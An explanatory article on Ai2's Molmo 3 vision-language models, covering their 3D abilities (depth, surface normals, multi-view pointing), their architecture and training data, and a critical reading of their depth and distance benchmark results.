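# Molmo 3: Ai2's open vision-language model with 3D understanding

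## What Ai2 released, and the ideas needed to follow it

Molmo 3 is a family of two vision-language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released on December 3, 2026. A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images or video together with text and answers questions about what they show. Most VLMs answer in words. Molmo 3 can also give the distance in metres to a point in a photograph, the direction a surface faces, or the outline of an object, and it can find a point from one photograph in another. According to Ai2's announcement, *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026), the new models add these spatial abilities and should keep the general image and video abilities of their predecessor, Molmo 2.

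Molmo 3 comes in two sizes, 4B and 8B, where B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. Both are small for late 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, one of the open models Ai2 compares them with, has 27 billion. The download page, Ai2's *Molmo3* collection, lists the two models at 5 and 9 billion, presumably because their names count only the language model, not the parts that handle images.

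### Ai2 and its week of releases

The late Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014. Ai2 works on AI models, robotics and conservation software. Many companies release open weights, so anyone may download a model's parameters and run it, but keep the training data and code private. Ai2 tries to publish those too. Ai2 (2025) wrote in its December 2025 newsletter that all its releases that year had followed this principle. It also reported that in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA jointly awarded $152 million to a project led by Ai2's Noah Smith on open AI infrastructure for science.

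Molmo 3 was the last of four releases in a week titled "Beyond the Model". The first three were Olmicro, DR Tulu 2 and MolmoWeb 2. Olmicro is a suite of five small language models for studying how abilities develop during training. DR Tulu 2 is a research agent that learned entirely in simulated search environments, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. MolmoWeb 2 is a family of agents that operate web pages by sight. Wiggers (2026) announced it in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* one day before Molmo 3.

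Ai2 gave its reasons on the Monday of that week. Researchers often get only a model's final weights, which aren't enough to work out how it came to behave as it does. The institute argued that outsiders had already used its open material to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge that would have stayed hidden in a closed system. By contrast, Faisal (2026), in *Ai2 Releases Molmo 3, an Open AI Model That Sees in 3D*, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek said in the same week that it may stop opening its most powerful models because of safety concerns. The two positions are probably less opposed than they sound, since DeepSeek was talking about its strongest systems and Molmo 3 is a small model for perception.

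### Vision-language models and grounding

A VLM is built around an ordinary language model, which works on a sequence of tokens. These are short pieces of text that the model represents as vectors, or lists of numbers. To put an image into the same form, a second component, the vision encoder, cuts it into small square patches and turns them into vectors. A connector then feeds these vectors to the language model in one sequence with the words of the question, and the language model produces the answer token by token. Video makes the sequence longer. In Molmo 2, for example, the connector puts time stamps between the frames so that the model can match each frame to a moment in the clip.

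Developers usually start from an already trained language model, called the backbone, rather than train all of this from scratch. For Molmo 3, Ai2 used two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as backbones.

A VLM's answers are hard to check when they contain only words. If someone asks how many mugs are on a table and the model answers "four", it may have located four mugs or just produced a plausible number, and the answer looks the same either way. If it puts a dot on each mug, a person can check the count at a glance. Tying words to places this way is called grounding. Ai2's *MolmoPoint* (2026) lists some uses, including showing a robot where to grasp a mug, identifying the correct button in a screenshot, and counting or following objects across the frames of a video.

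The place can be given as a point, a box or a segmentation mask. A point is the simplest and is often enough. A box also shows the object's rough extent. A segmentation mask is the set of all pixels that belong to the object, so it follows the outline exactly, including the handle of the mug.

All three are two-dimensional, though. A point on a mug is given as a column and a row in a grid of pixels, but a robot's hand also needs the distance to that point.

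### Why a photograph leaves distance open

A camera records where light rays land on its sensor. It does not record how far each ray has travelled. Everything along one line of sight falls on the same pixel, and the camera shows whichever thing comes first. For an object that faces the camera, the geometry comes down to one formula:

h = f × H / Z

Here h is the height of the object's image on the sensor, H is its real height, Z is its distance from the camera, and f is the focal length of the lens. If H and Z both double, h stays the same. A cat 25 centimetres tall at 3.2 metres therefore appears as tall in the picture as an animal of about 45 centimetres at 5.7 metres. Likewise, a perfect miniature of a room, photographed from close enough, gives the same picture as the real room.

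An object's size in the picture also depends on the focal length. Doubling the focal length makes a cat 6.4 metres away look as large as it would at 3.2 metres with the original lens setting. So getting measurements in metres from a picture also requires some idea of the camera's field of view, the angle the picture takes in, which narrows as the lens zooms in. Molmo 3 can estimate this angle too.

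People can judge distances fairly well with one eye shut. They use the known size of familiar things like cats, the regular way floors recede, and the fact that near objects cover far ones. A model trained on many images with known distances can learn the same regularities. It is still inferring distance from clues, so it will probably go wrong where the clues mislead, as with a lifelike toy or a poster of a landscape.

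A second photograph from another position adds information about distance, because when the camera moves sideways, near things shift across the picture more than far things do. The sizes of the shifts can be used to work out relative distances. Finding absolute distance takes one more fact, such as how far the camera moved or the true size of something in view. Measuring a shift requires knowing which pixel in the second picture shows the same point as a given pixel in the first. Sometimes no pixel does, because an object such as a chair blocks the view. Matching points between views is a task of its own, which Ai2 calls multi-view pointing.

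Orientation has the same kind of ambiguity. A round plate at a slant and an oval plate seen straight on can both look like the same ellipse. The direction a surface faces is usually described by its surface normal, which is the direction at right angles to the surface. A floor's normal points up at the ceiling, and a wall's points straight out into the room.

### The three cats

Ai2 introduced these tasks with pictures of a home with three cats. 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes them one by one. A black-and-white cat is on the floor, an orange one is on a cat tree, and a grey one is on a bed in the bedroom behind them. When the user asks how far each cat is from the camera, Molmo 3 estimates 3.2 metres for the black-and-white cat, 3.5 for the orange one and 5.7 for the grey one.

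智东西 found this broadly in line with the layout of the picture. A viewer can check the order by eye, with the grey cat farthest away, but can't tell whether the orange cat sits 30 centimetres behind the other one. Checking the distances requires pictures for which the true values are known, and Ai2's depth benchmark consists of points with such reference values.

Next the user asks which way the floor and the side walls face, and the model responds with text and arrows. The following example returns to the grey cat, this time in three views of the same room. The model finds the cat in two of them and outputs "not visible" for the third, where something hides it. The third answer is arguably the most interesting, because a system that always has to mark a point would have marked a piece of furniture, and a robot acting on that mark would reach for the wrong thing.

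The last two pictures show the older, two-dimensional kind of grounding. The model marks three cats when asked for all of them and one when asked for the orange cat. It can also trace each cat's outline as a mask. Ai2 hand-picked these examples, so they are more useful for explaining the tasks than for measuring how often the model gets them right.

Local Model Watch's *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of Ai2's documentation, lists abilities that the cat pictures don't show: drawing boxes in three dimensions, giving the distance between two points in a scene, answering questions about spatial relations, and giving instructions that mark where to grip or press something and which way to move it. The models accept text, one or several images, video, points that the user marks and, optionally, a depth map, which gives a distance for each pixel. They work only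 in English. Ai2 rules out several uses, including coding, operating a computer and directly predicting a robot's actions. It has a separate line of models, MolmoAct, for robot control.

### From Molmo to Molmo 3

The first Molmo, released in 2024, stood out for its ability to point at things in images. SiliconANGLE's *Allen Institute for AI introduces Molmo 2, bringing open video understanding* (2025) says it could pick out and tag objects where other models only described them. Faisal is therefore wrong about Molmo when he writes that earlier open vision models could describe a photo "but not really locate things inside it". Ai2's *molmo learns to point and act* describes the 2024 release as a bet that an open model could match closed ones and also give researchers something they could inspect. People downloaded the model millions of times, and other developers widely used its training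 data, a collection called PixMo.

Molmo 2 followed on December 11, 2025, and extended pointing from single images to video and sets of images. Ai2's *Molmo 2* (2025) gives the example of asking how many times a robot grasps a red block. The model returns a point and a time stamp for every grasp, so the user gets the evidence along with the count. The model can also track objects, which means giving each one an identity and keeping that identity when the object is hidden and then reappears.

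*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the release. According to its abstract on the site of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, the strongest video models were proprietary, and the best open-weight ones either learned from the output of those proprietary models or were released without their training data and recipe. Anyone who wanted to improve on them in the open had no foundation to start from. Ai2 therefore made its own data, creating nine new datasets. For one of them, people described video clips aloud at length, which gave captions that average hundreds of words per video.

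In Ai2's tests a year ago, the 8B version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72B Molmo at pointing in images and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at tracking. It was trained on 9.19 million videos, while PerceptionLM, a comparable model from Meta, was trained on 72.5 million. No model in the comparison reached 40% accuracy at counting things in video. The closed models that Ai2 now compares itself with are at least a generation newer.

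Ai2's *How Molmo 2's open release helped an MIT researcher rethink fish tracking* describes how Kai Van Brunt of MIT turned Molmo 2 into Molmo2Fish, an experimental tracker for salmon in sonar footage that can fix some of its mistakes when a user describes them in everyday language. Sonar images look little like the videos used to train most models, so this work would have been difficult with a closed model, which outsiders can query but not retrain as they please.

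Molmo 2 could follow a cup across a video and identify when it fell, but it could only locate the cup within the two-dimensional frame. Molmo 3 adds depth, surface direction, 3D boxes and matching between views. It also outlines objects itself.

Ai2's claims for Molmo 3 vary with the models it is compared with. The Japanese news site らぼまる reproduces their wording in *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026). Ai2 claims the lead in multi-view pointing over all the VLMs it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and says Molmo 3 beats those two at predicting depth and surface direction at a given point. For ordinary pointing in a flat image and for questions about space, it claims a lead only over general-purpose models with open weights. 智东西 counts 13 abilities in Ai2's overall comparison, with Molmo 3 8B ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 11 and ahead of Qwen3.8-27B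 on all of them. This is a striking result for a model of 8 billion parameters, though much of the comparison covers skills that Ai2 set out to train.

With these additions, Molmo 3 seems on the whole to retain the general abilities of Molmo 2, as Wiggers says, but Local Model Watch notes that Ai2 reports small drops on tasks with long videos. Molmo 2 had a third version built on Olmo, Ai2's own language model, for researchers who wanted every part of the system open to inspection, including the language model. Molmo 3 has no equivalent so far, as both of its models start from Qwen3.

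## How the model is built and trained

Ai2 built Molmo 3 from existing language and vision models rather than training Molmo 2 further. According to Local Model Watch, the 8B model started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the 4B model from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (2507 stands for July 2025). Both took their vision encoder from SigLIP 2, a family of image models from Google. OpenRouter's *AllenAI* (2026), a page in a catalogue of hosted models, lists the same two components for the 8B version of Molmo 2.

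The new 8B model judges distances better than the old one, though its language model is no stronger. The improvement must come from the data and training that Ai2 applied to that language model, and from some new output parts. Molmo 3 also had to learn Molmo 2's skills from scratch.

### From pixels to an answer

Molmo 3's vision encoder accepts only small square images of a fixed size, so the software first cuts each photo into crops, at most eight by default. The method comes from Molmo 2. Clark and colleagues explain that one extra crop in that model shows the whole photo shrunk to fit, while the others tile it at higher resolution. The tiles overlap, presumably so that a small detail at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. If the photo is too large for the tiles, the software shrinks it until it fits.

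Molmo 2's crops are 378 pixels on each side. If Molmo 3 keeps that size, eight crops hold at most 1.1 million pixels, and the phone photo loses more than nine tenths of its pixels before it reaches the encoder. This hardly matters for recognizing a cat on a bed, but it could matter a lot for reading the label on a bottle across the room. Molmo 2 also used eight crops in training but went up to 24 when answering questions. Molmo 3 users can raise the limit with the `max_crops` setting, which probably helps with small or distant things but uses more memory and time.

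The encoder divides each crop into a grid of 27 by 27 patches. Its layers repeatedly mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of grey fur also contains some information about the cat and the bed around it.

In Molmo 2, the connector takes vectors from two layers of the encoder, the ninth-from-last and the third-to-last, as in the original Molmo. A plausible reason for using both is that earlier layers of such encoders tend to keep more local detail, and later ones more information about what a thing is. The connector then merges each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector and converts it to the length the language model requires, which leaves fewer than 200 vectors per crop. With eight tiles and the overview, the photo comes to roughly 1,800 vectors at most, about as much input as a text of well over a thousand words. Molmo 3's connector presumably works in much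 the same way.

Language models normally let each token draw only on the tokens before it. This suits text, which the model writes from left to right, but image tokens have an order only because the software reads the image row by row. Molmo 2 therefore lets visual tokens draw on each other in both directions, and Clark and colleagues report notable gains from the change.

When the answer is a place in the image, Molmo 3 picks out the point or mask using special tokens and separate output parts, called heads, rather than writing coordinates as text.

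The model processes video in a similar way, but with only one crop per frame. Users can also mark a point in the image and ask about it, which is easier than describing which of four identical chairs they mean. A robot with a depth sensor can supply a depth map alongside the photo, giving the model measured distances. Local Model Watch lists the model's outputs as text, points, masks, depth, surface normals, directions of movement and 3D boxes.

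Molmo 3 can't take text with images placed between the paragraphs, as in an illustrated manual. It also can't take a video and a separate image in the same request, so a user can't supply a photo of a lost dog and ask where that dog appears in a recording.

### Why the 8B model has nine billion parameters

Ai2 lists 9 billion parameters for the 8B model. Most of these are in Qwen3-8B, which has about 8.2 billion. The "so400m" version of the SigLIP 2 encoder, which both models use, adds about 0.4 billion. The total of 8.6 billion rounds to 9 billion even without the connector and the output heads.

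The same sum for the smaller model is 4.0 plus 0.4, or 4.4 billion, which rounds to 4 rather than the listed 5. The connector, the heads and any other additions must therefore add at least 0.1 billion.

The larger parameter count is the relevant one for choosing hardware. The sample code for the 8B model stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model takes up about 18 gigabytes of memory before it processes any images.

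### Two stages of training

In each training step, the model gets an image or video, a question and a reference answer. The training program measures the probability the model gave the reference answer and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. According to 智东西, Ai2 trained both models this way in two stages.

The first stage uses only single images. The model learns to describe them, locate and count objects, estimate depth and tell which way surfaces face. Ai2 drew about 12.9 million training samples in this stage. The second stage adds video and sets of images, and tasks that need more than one picture, such as finding the same point from another viewpoint. It also covers questions about space and actions. It has 22.32 million unique examples, and each training sequence holds up to 8 images or 128 video frames.

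The 12.9 million total is the number of draws, which may include repeats of the same example, while the 22.32 million total is the number of distinct examples in the pool, however often the model saw each one. The two totals therefore don't show how long one stage was relative to the other.

Molmo 2's first training stage consisted of captioning and pointing. For Molmo 3, Ai2 added depth and surface direction to this stage, so the model learns about geometry before it sees any video. This order seems sensible because a photo takes much less computing to process than a sequence of 128 frames, and matching a point between two views is probably easier for a model that already has some idea of the scene's shape.

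Molmo 2 also had a short third training stage, which used the same data but with sequences of up to 384 frames. Molmo 3 has only two stages and no equivalent of this one, which may affect its results on long video.

Training on examples of such different lengths can waste space, because a question about one photo fills only a small part of a sequence that has room for 128 frames. For Molmo 2, Clark and colleagues packed several short examples into one sequence and blocked attention between them, so that an answer about one photo can't draw on another photo in the same sequence. They also grouped questions about the same image in a structure they call a message tree. The model processes the image once, and each question branches off from it without access to the other questions and their answers. They report that packing and message trees sped up training dramatically. For Molmo 3, Ai2 likewise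 groups questions about the same images in its spatial data.

Molmo 2's new video captions average 924 words, while the answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. If every token counted equally, a caption would influence the model hundreds of times as much as a short answer. Clark and colleagues therefore weighted tokens differently depending on the task, and found that this improved performance.

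### Teaching the old skills again

A neural network trained only on new tasks tends to lose its old skills, because the training changes the parameters those skills depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to include old examples in the new training data. Ai2 does this in the second stage, which combines Molmo 2's fine-tuning data, samples from the first stage and data for the new tasks.

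The first-stage samples are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned about depth and surface direction while it learns about video. Because Molmo 3 started from Qwen3, it had no earlier skill at tracking or video pointing, so Molmo 2's data has to teach both from scratch.

Clark and colleagues sort Molmo 2's fine-tuning data into seven groups:

| Kind of data | Examples (millions) | How they adjusted it |
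|---|---|---|
| Captions and long answers, images and video | 1.2 | |
| Short questions about images | 2.4 | |
| Short questions about video | 2.4 | Drawn less often, because scores level off quickly |
| Pointing in images | 1.1 | Drawn less often, because the first stage covers it |
| Pointing in video | 0.37 | Drawn more often, because the model learns it slowly |
| Tracking in video | 0.80 | More weight on rare kinds of object |
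| Text only | 0.99 | |

The text-only group comes from Tulu, Ai2's collection for training language models, and helps preserve the language ability the model inherits from Qwen3. It made up 9.1% of Molmo 2's training data in this stage.

Pointing and tracking in video together account for about an eighth of the examples in the table but 27% of the draws, so a group's size is a poor guide to its influence. The table has about 9.3 million examples in total, including images and text. When Ai2 released Molmo 2, it gave a figure of 9.19 million "videos", which is probably this same total. If so, the model saw far fewer videos than that figure suggests.

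If Ai2 reused all of Molmo 2's data and counts examples the same way, that data makes up around 40% of the new pool. Its share of training depends on the sampling rates, which could be quite different this time because there are so many new tasks.

### What the older data consists of

Human annotators did much of the work on this data. To caption 104,000 videos, they described short clips aloud and then summarised the whole video. Speech-recognition software transcribed the spoken descriptions, a language model tidied the text, and the original Molmo added visual details from single frames that the speakers had left out. For video pointing, annotators found the frame where an object appears and clicked on the object, producing more than 650,000 queries on 280,000 videos. The targets include objects, animals, actions and glitches in AI-generated clips.

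Other parts of the training data are synthetic. A captioning model trained on the human descriptions wrote scene-by-scene captions for 200,000 more videos, and a language model turned these into a million questions and answers. Errors in the captions would carry over into the answers, because the language model worked only from the text and some basic facts about each video.

Clark and colleagues write that they built all of their data without distilling from proprietary models, meaning without training on those models' output. This holds for the visual information but not for all of the wording. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model, drafted the first answers to a set of 140,000 questions about videos. It worked from captions by an early version of Molmo 2, without access to the videos, and annotators then accepted each draft or improved it in dialogue with Claude. Molmo 3 presumably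 inherits some of Claude's wording.

The older data may also limit Molmo 3's tracking. At its release, Molmo 2 could follow only about ten objects at once, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI rivals Google, Meta and OpenAI*. In that article, Ranjay Krishna, who led the project, blamed a lack of examples with very crowded scenes. The human-made tracking set is consistent with this, since its 15,000 queries cover an average of 2.28 objects each. Molmo 3's new datasets are mostly about geometry, space and actions, so it probably still can't track large numbers of objects at once.

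### Images, short clips and long video

Wiggers says Molmo 3 keeps up with Molmo 2 on images and video. Molmo 2 was fairly strong at some video tasks and weak at others. In Clark and colleagues' tests, it scored 38.4 at pointing in video, against 20.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The measure, F1, combines the share of the model's points that are right with the share of the targets that it finds. At tracking, it scored 56.2 against Gemini's 41.1, on a scale that averages how well the areas and the outlines match. Human judges ranked its answers level with or above those of other open-weight models, and above those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. But it counted things in video correctly only 35.5% of the time, compared with 29.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so Molmo 3 could match Molmo 2 at counting and still be unreliable.

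The exception is long video, which showed a small reported drop and was already a weak point. GeekWire reported at Molmo 2's launch that the model did well on short clips, but that analysing longer footage would take more computing than Ai2 was willing to use. The number of frames explains much of this. Molmo 2 normally takes two frames per second, so 128 frames cover 64 seconds. For longer videos, the software spreads the same 128 frames evenly over the full length. In a ten-minute video this gives one frame every 4.7 seconds, so a cup could easily fall off a table between two frames.

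Sampling 384 frames shrinks the gap between them to 1.6 seconds, but makes the sequence three times as long. Because the model compares tokens with each other, it must make roughly nine times as many comparisons. OpenRouter serves Molmo2-8B with a 37,000-token context, so 384 frames fit only if each is coarse enough to use fewer than 100 tokens, about half as many as one crop of a photo.

The missing third stage may well be the cause of the drop.

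## Estimating depth, distance and the camera's field of view

In its first training stage, Molmo 3 learns to estimate depth from single photos. To give that depth in metres, it has to estimate the camera's field of view and the real size of the objects in the picture.

### From pixels to metres

Turned round, the formula for the size of an object's image gives the object's distance:

Z = f × H / h

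H is the object's real size in metres and h its size in the picture, in pixels. The focal length f then has to be in pixels too. It follows from the field of view θ and the width w of the picture:

f = (w / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels wide, and an object half a metre across covers 100 of them. If the field of view is 60 degrees, the focal length f is 500 / tan 30° = 866 pixels, and the object is 866 × 0.5 / 100 = 4.33 metres away. If the field of view is 65 degrees, f drops to 785 pixels and the distance to 3.92 metres, almost a tenth less. An error in the object's assumed size also changes the result. If the object is really 60 centimetres across, its distance with a 60-degree field of view is 5.20 metres.

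Cropping, which people often do before posting photos, makes this worse. If someone keeps only the middle 500 pixels of the picture, the object still covers 100 pixels, but the field of view shrinks to about 32 degrees. A model that still assumed 60 degrees would put the object at 2.17 metres, half the true distance.

A picture often contains evidence of its field of view. In a room, the skirting board and ceiling edge of one wall converge towards a point, usually outside the frame, and those of the next wall converge towards another. If the camera is level, the picture uncropped and the corner square, f is the square root of the product of the two points' distances from the centre of the picture. Points 750 pixels to the left and 1,000 to the right give √(750 × 1,000) = 866 pixels, the same as for the 60-degree camera. A photo of a meadow has no such lines, so its field of view is much harder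 to estimate.

Molmo 3 probably doesn't go through these steps one by one. Training on many photos with known depths strengthens whatever combination of clues leads to the right depth. Local Model Watch explains that users can ask for the depth of a marked point or of an object named in words, and separately for the field of view.

### The factor of 1.25

Researchers often score depth estimates with a measure written δ1.25. It is the share of estimates that differ from the true value by a factor of less than 1.25. *MeRM* (2026), a paper on building 3D models from images, gives the condition that each point has to meet, with d for the estimate and d* for the true depth:

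max(d / d*, d* / d) < 1.25

Molmo 3's estimate of 5.7 metres for the grey cat passes if the true distance is between 4.56 and 7.13 metres, which is a wide range. The model put the other two cats at 3.2 and 3.5 metres, and both estimates would pass even if the first cat were actually at 3.5 metres and the second at 3.2.

A factor of 1.25 is a very generous margin for a robot, and a good score at that threshold is little evidence of accuracy to the centimetre. An estimate of 60 centimetres passes for a mug 50 centimetres away, though a gripper sent to that distance would close behind the mug. *SpatialArena* (2026), a comparison of models that recover 3D geometry, also counts the estimates that fall within a factor of 1.03. Its leading model, VGGT-Ω, has 89.8% of its estimates within a factor of 1.25 but only 49.9% within 1.03.

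The measure also counts all misses equally, whether an estimate is 30% too high or ten times too high, so MeRM reports the average relative error as well.

For comparison, a program that ignored the image and always answered "three metres" would pass about 19% of the time if true depths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10 metres.

### The DepthPoints data

Ai2 made a new dataset, DepthPoints, to teach depth. According to 智东西, it did so because existing spatial data was scattered across many tasks and formats, and most images with 3D labels showed either interiors or traffic. DepthPoints pairs points in images with their depths, and Ai2 checked each point's label before keeping it. Ai2 has used the same check on more than 30 data sources across DepthPoints and its new datasets on surface direction and multi-view pointing.

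Using single points instead of complete depth maps lets Ai2 draw on incomplete sources and take only the points it has reason to trust. A depth sensor may return nothing for a window or a shiny kettle, and a 3D reconstruction has holes wherever too few photos overlap. But the rejected points are probably the difficult ones, such as those on glass, thin railings and the edges of objects, so the model gets little training on them. If Ai2 chose its test points the same way, the test also contains few of them.

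The variety of scenes probably matters as much as the quality of the labels. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) describes how the first depth models learned from a single kind of scene, so a model was good at rooms or at streets but not both. MiDaS and DPT then learned from many datasets at once, but this meant they could give only relative depth, not depth in metres.

Later models recovered distances in metres by accounting for the camera. Metric3D converts every picture to match one standard camera. For instance, enlarging the 65-degree picture by about 10% gives it the same focal length in pixels as the 60-degree one, so a half-metre object at a given distance covers the same number of pixels in both. UniDepth estimates the camera's properties along with the depth.

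### What the models scored

Depth-Eval is Ai2's own benchmark. It takes the δ1.25 score on each of 17 datasets and averages them. These are the scores that 智东西 and Local Model Watch reproduce:

| Model | Kind of model | Depth-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo 3 4B | VLM trained on depth among other tasks | 83.6 |
| Molmo 3 8B | VLM trained on depth among other tasks | 83.0 |
| MoGe-2 | Specialist vision model | 63.9 |
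| Gemini 4 Argon | General VLM, closed | 62.0 |
| DepthLM (12B) | VLM trained for depth | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General VLM, open weights | 36.7 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the best score of the closed models, 62.0, so GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than that if Ai2 ran it on this test. Qwen3.8-27B, which has more than three times as many parameters as Molmo 3 8B, scores about twice what the constant guess would score under the assumption above.

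An average over 17 datasets can be high even if the model does very badly on one of them. A model that scored 88% on sixteen of them and 3% on the last would also average 83.0%. Someone who wants to use Molmo 3 on warehouse footage, for example, should look at the results for similar scenes or compare a few of its estimates with tape measurements.

The second benchmark, Distance-Eval, tests estimates of the 3D distance between two points in the picture, using the same factor of 1.25. Molmo 3 4B gets 77.3% and the 8B model 76.0%. Gemini 4 Argon gets 58.3%, GPT-6 Astra 55.2% and Qwen3.8-27B 36.3%.

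Estimating the distance between two points is sometimes harder than estimating depth. Suppose two points lie in almost the same direction, one 5 metres away and the other 6. Depth estimates of 5.5 and 5.4 metres would both pass, but they put the points 10 centimetres apart when the true gap is a metre. If both depth estimates were 10% too high, the estimated gap would be 1.1 metres, which would pass.

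Estimating the distance between two points can be easier than estimating depth when the points are side by side. If an object half a metre across covers 100 pixels, two points at the object's depth and 200 pixels apart must be a metre apart, whatever the field of view. Molmo 3 and Gemini 4 Argon score only four to seven points lower on Distance-Eval than on Depth-Eval. This may be because the models mostly misjudge the overall scale of a scene, which affects depths and distances between points in the same proportion. However, this is only a guess, since the two tests may contain different images.

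Ai2 also tested the model's field-of-view estimates on two existing datasets. MegaDepth consists of internet photos of landmarks, taken with many different cameras. Stanford2D3D shows the insides of university and office buildings. The errors below are presumably in degrees. The last column shows how overestimating a 60-degree field of view by each error would affect the estimated distance to the half-metre object from before, which is really 4.33 metres away.

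| Dataset | Model | Error | Resulting distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaDepth | Molmo 3 4B and 8B | 2.3 | 4.14 |
| MegaDepth | Claude Fable 5.2, best closed model | 3.6 | 4.03 |
| MegaDepth | Gemma 4 12B, best other open model | 14.1 | 3.31 |
| Stanford2D3D | Molmo 3 4B | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Stanford2D3D | Molmo 3 8B | 4.6 | 3.95 |
| Stanford2D3D | GPT-6 Astra, best closed model | 7.0 | 3.78 |
| Stanford2D3D | Gemma 4 26B A4B, best other open model | 13.2 | 3.37 |

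An estimate must be above 3.46 metres to pass for this object. For Google's two Gemma models, the error about the camera would be enough to fail the test even with a perfect estimate of the object's size. The best closed models lose only 7 to 13% this way, so their errors in depth must come mostly from something else, at least on pictures like these. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the best closed model at judging the camera on MegaDepth, but Gemini 4 Argon was the best at estimating depth.

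Molmo 3 4B outperforms the 8B model on Depth-Eval, Distance-Eval and Stanford2D3D, and matches it on MegaDepth. The margins are small enough that another training run might reverse them, but doubling the size of the language model did not improve results on these benchmarks. The language model may add little once the scene has been recognised. The 4B model is the obvious choice for someone who only wants distances.

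### Why such small models lead

Ai2 trained Molmo 3 on exactly this task, with a dataset made for it, while Google, OpenAI and Alibaba presumably devoted little of their training to the depth of marked points. This difference is probably the main explanation, and other work supports it. In *DepthEvidence*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) also trained a 4B model to predict metric depth and to use its predictions when answering questions. The model did best of the methods they tested at giving the depth of individual objects and broadly kept its general abilities, so a small model can evidently learn this task with training.

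But training on depth is not enough, as DepthLM's score shows. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2025) noted in *DepthLM* that specialist vision models estimated depth better than people, while VLMs as advanced as GPT-5 struggled. They trained an ordinary VLM on depth without changing its design, and it became more than twice as accurate as the most advanced general VLMs of the time. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, now beats it by almost ten points on Depth-Eval. Either general models have improved a great deal in a year or Depth-Eval contains many scenes that DepthLM was not prepared for, and both may well be true.

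DepthLM also bears on how to ask a general model about depth. Cai and colleagues traced much of the weakness of VLMs to differences between cameras and to trouble working out which pixel the question was about. To address the second problem, they drew a marker on the image instead of giving coordinates in text. A model given "the point at column 412, row 230" may report an accurate depth for the wrong point, and near the edge of a chair, an error of a few pixels can mean measuring the wall behind it. Molmo 3 has its own way of taking in points and draws on years of pointing data, so some of its lead over general models could come from finding the point more accurately rather than from estimating depth better.

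The word "distance" can also be ambiguous. Depth datasets often record how far a point is in front of the camera, measured along the direction the lens points. *EgoDepth-Bench* (2026), a test of depth estimates for work done by hand, scores this quantity and converts straight-line distances to it. An object at the edge of a 60-degree picture that is 4 metres away in a straight line is only 3.46 metres in front of the camera. A general model that gave the straight-line distance perfectly would be off by more than half the error the test allows, and at the edge of a wide-angle picture it would fail. Molmo 3 learns whichever convention its labels follow, but a fair prompt has to state the convention for other models.

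According to 智东西, Qwen3.8-27B scored 36.3% on Distance-Eval when Ai2 tested it with thinking mode on, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This may not help it see much more accurately. Reasoning can turn a size and an angle into a distance, as in the example with the half-metre object, but it can't correct a misjudged size or angle. If general models score low because of such misjudgments, better prompts alone would not raise their scores very far.

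### Shared sources

A model has an advantage on a test if it trained on the same images, and a smaller one if it trained on other images from the same dataset. A dataset often comes from one or two cameras, so a model that has learned to recognise its images has in effect learned the field of view, which removes much of the uncertainty about scale.

This second kind of overlap seems likely here, because only a limited number of public image collections have measured depths, and Ai2 drew on more than 30 sources for its training labels and 17 datasets for the test. Training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is common practice in depth research, but it means that 83% may be too optimistic for images from other cameras. On the day of the release, Ai2's collection held the two models and no datasets, and Faisal reports that some of the data was still to come. Anyone who wants to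 search for shared images will probably have to wait for that data.

New test sets offer a quicker check. *UniMetric* (Li, 2026) introduced MetricBench in October 2026. Its twelve parts cover robots' surroundings, driving and roadside cameras, with true depths from sensors. EgoDepth-Bench followed in November. If Molmo 3 kept its lead on these, the worry about shared sources would mostly go away.

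### Comparing with specialists

The lead over MoGe-2 is the most surprising of these results, because MoGe-2 is a vision model built to recover a scene's geometry from a single picture. How impressive the lead is depends on how the comparison handles scale.

Many specialist models recover the shape of a scene well but get its size wrong. A model that places everything in a room at exactly twice the true distance scores 0% on its raw estimates, but 100% if the tester first multiplies them all by the number that best fits the true distances. *Physicl Scenes* (2026), a dataset of artist-made 3D scenes, reports the two kinds of score in separate tables. It scores the raw estimates for metric depth, and fits a scale and a shift to each frame before scoring relative depth. It also gives one model, Metric3Dv2, the true focal length, because that model can't produce estimates in metres without it.

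Aligning a model's estimates with the true depths before measuring the error can matter more than the choice of model. Depth Pro is a specialist model from Apple that estimates the focal length from the picture. On EgoDepth-Bench, its raw estimates of the depth of people's hands were off by 78 centimetres on average, while those of Depth Anything v2, after alignment, were off by 6.6 centimetres.

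MoGe-2's 63.9 looks like a raw score, calculated without using the true depths to correct its estimates. The first MoGe, which doesn't estimate depth in metres, reaches 86.7 on SpatialArena, presumably after such a correction. That would put it above Molmo 3, but the comparison would be unfair to Molmo 3, whose estimates aren't corrected. Raw scoring is the right choice for comparing how accurately the models estimate distances in metres from an ordinary photo, but it doesn't show which one captures the shape of a scene better.

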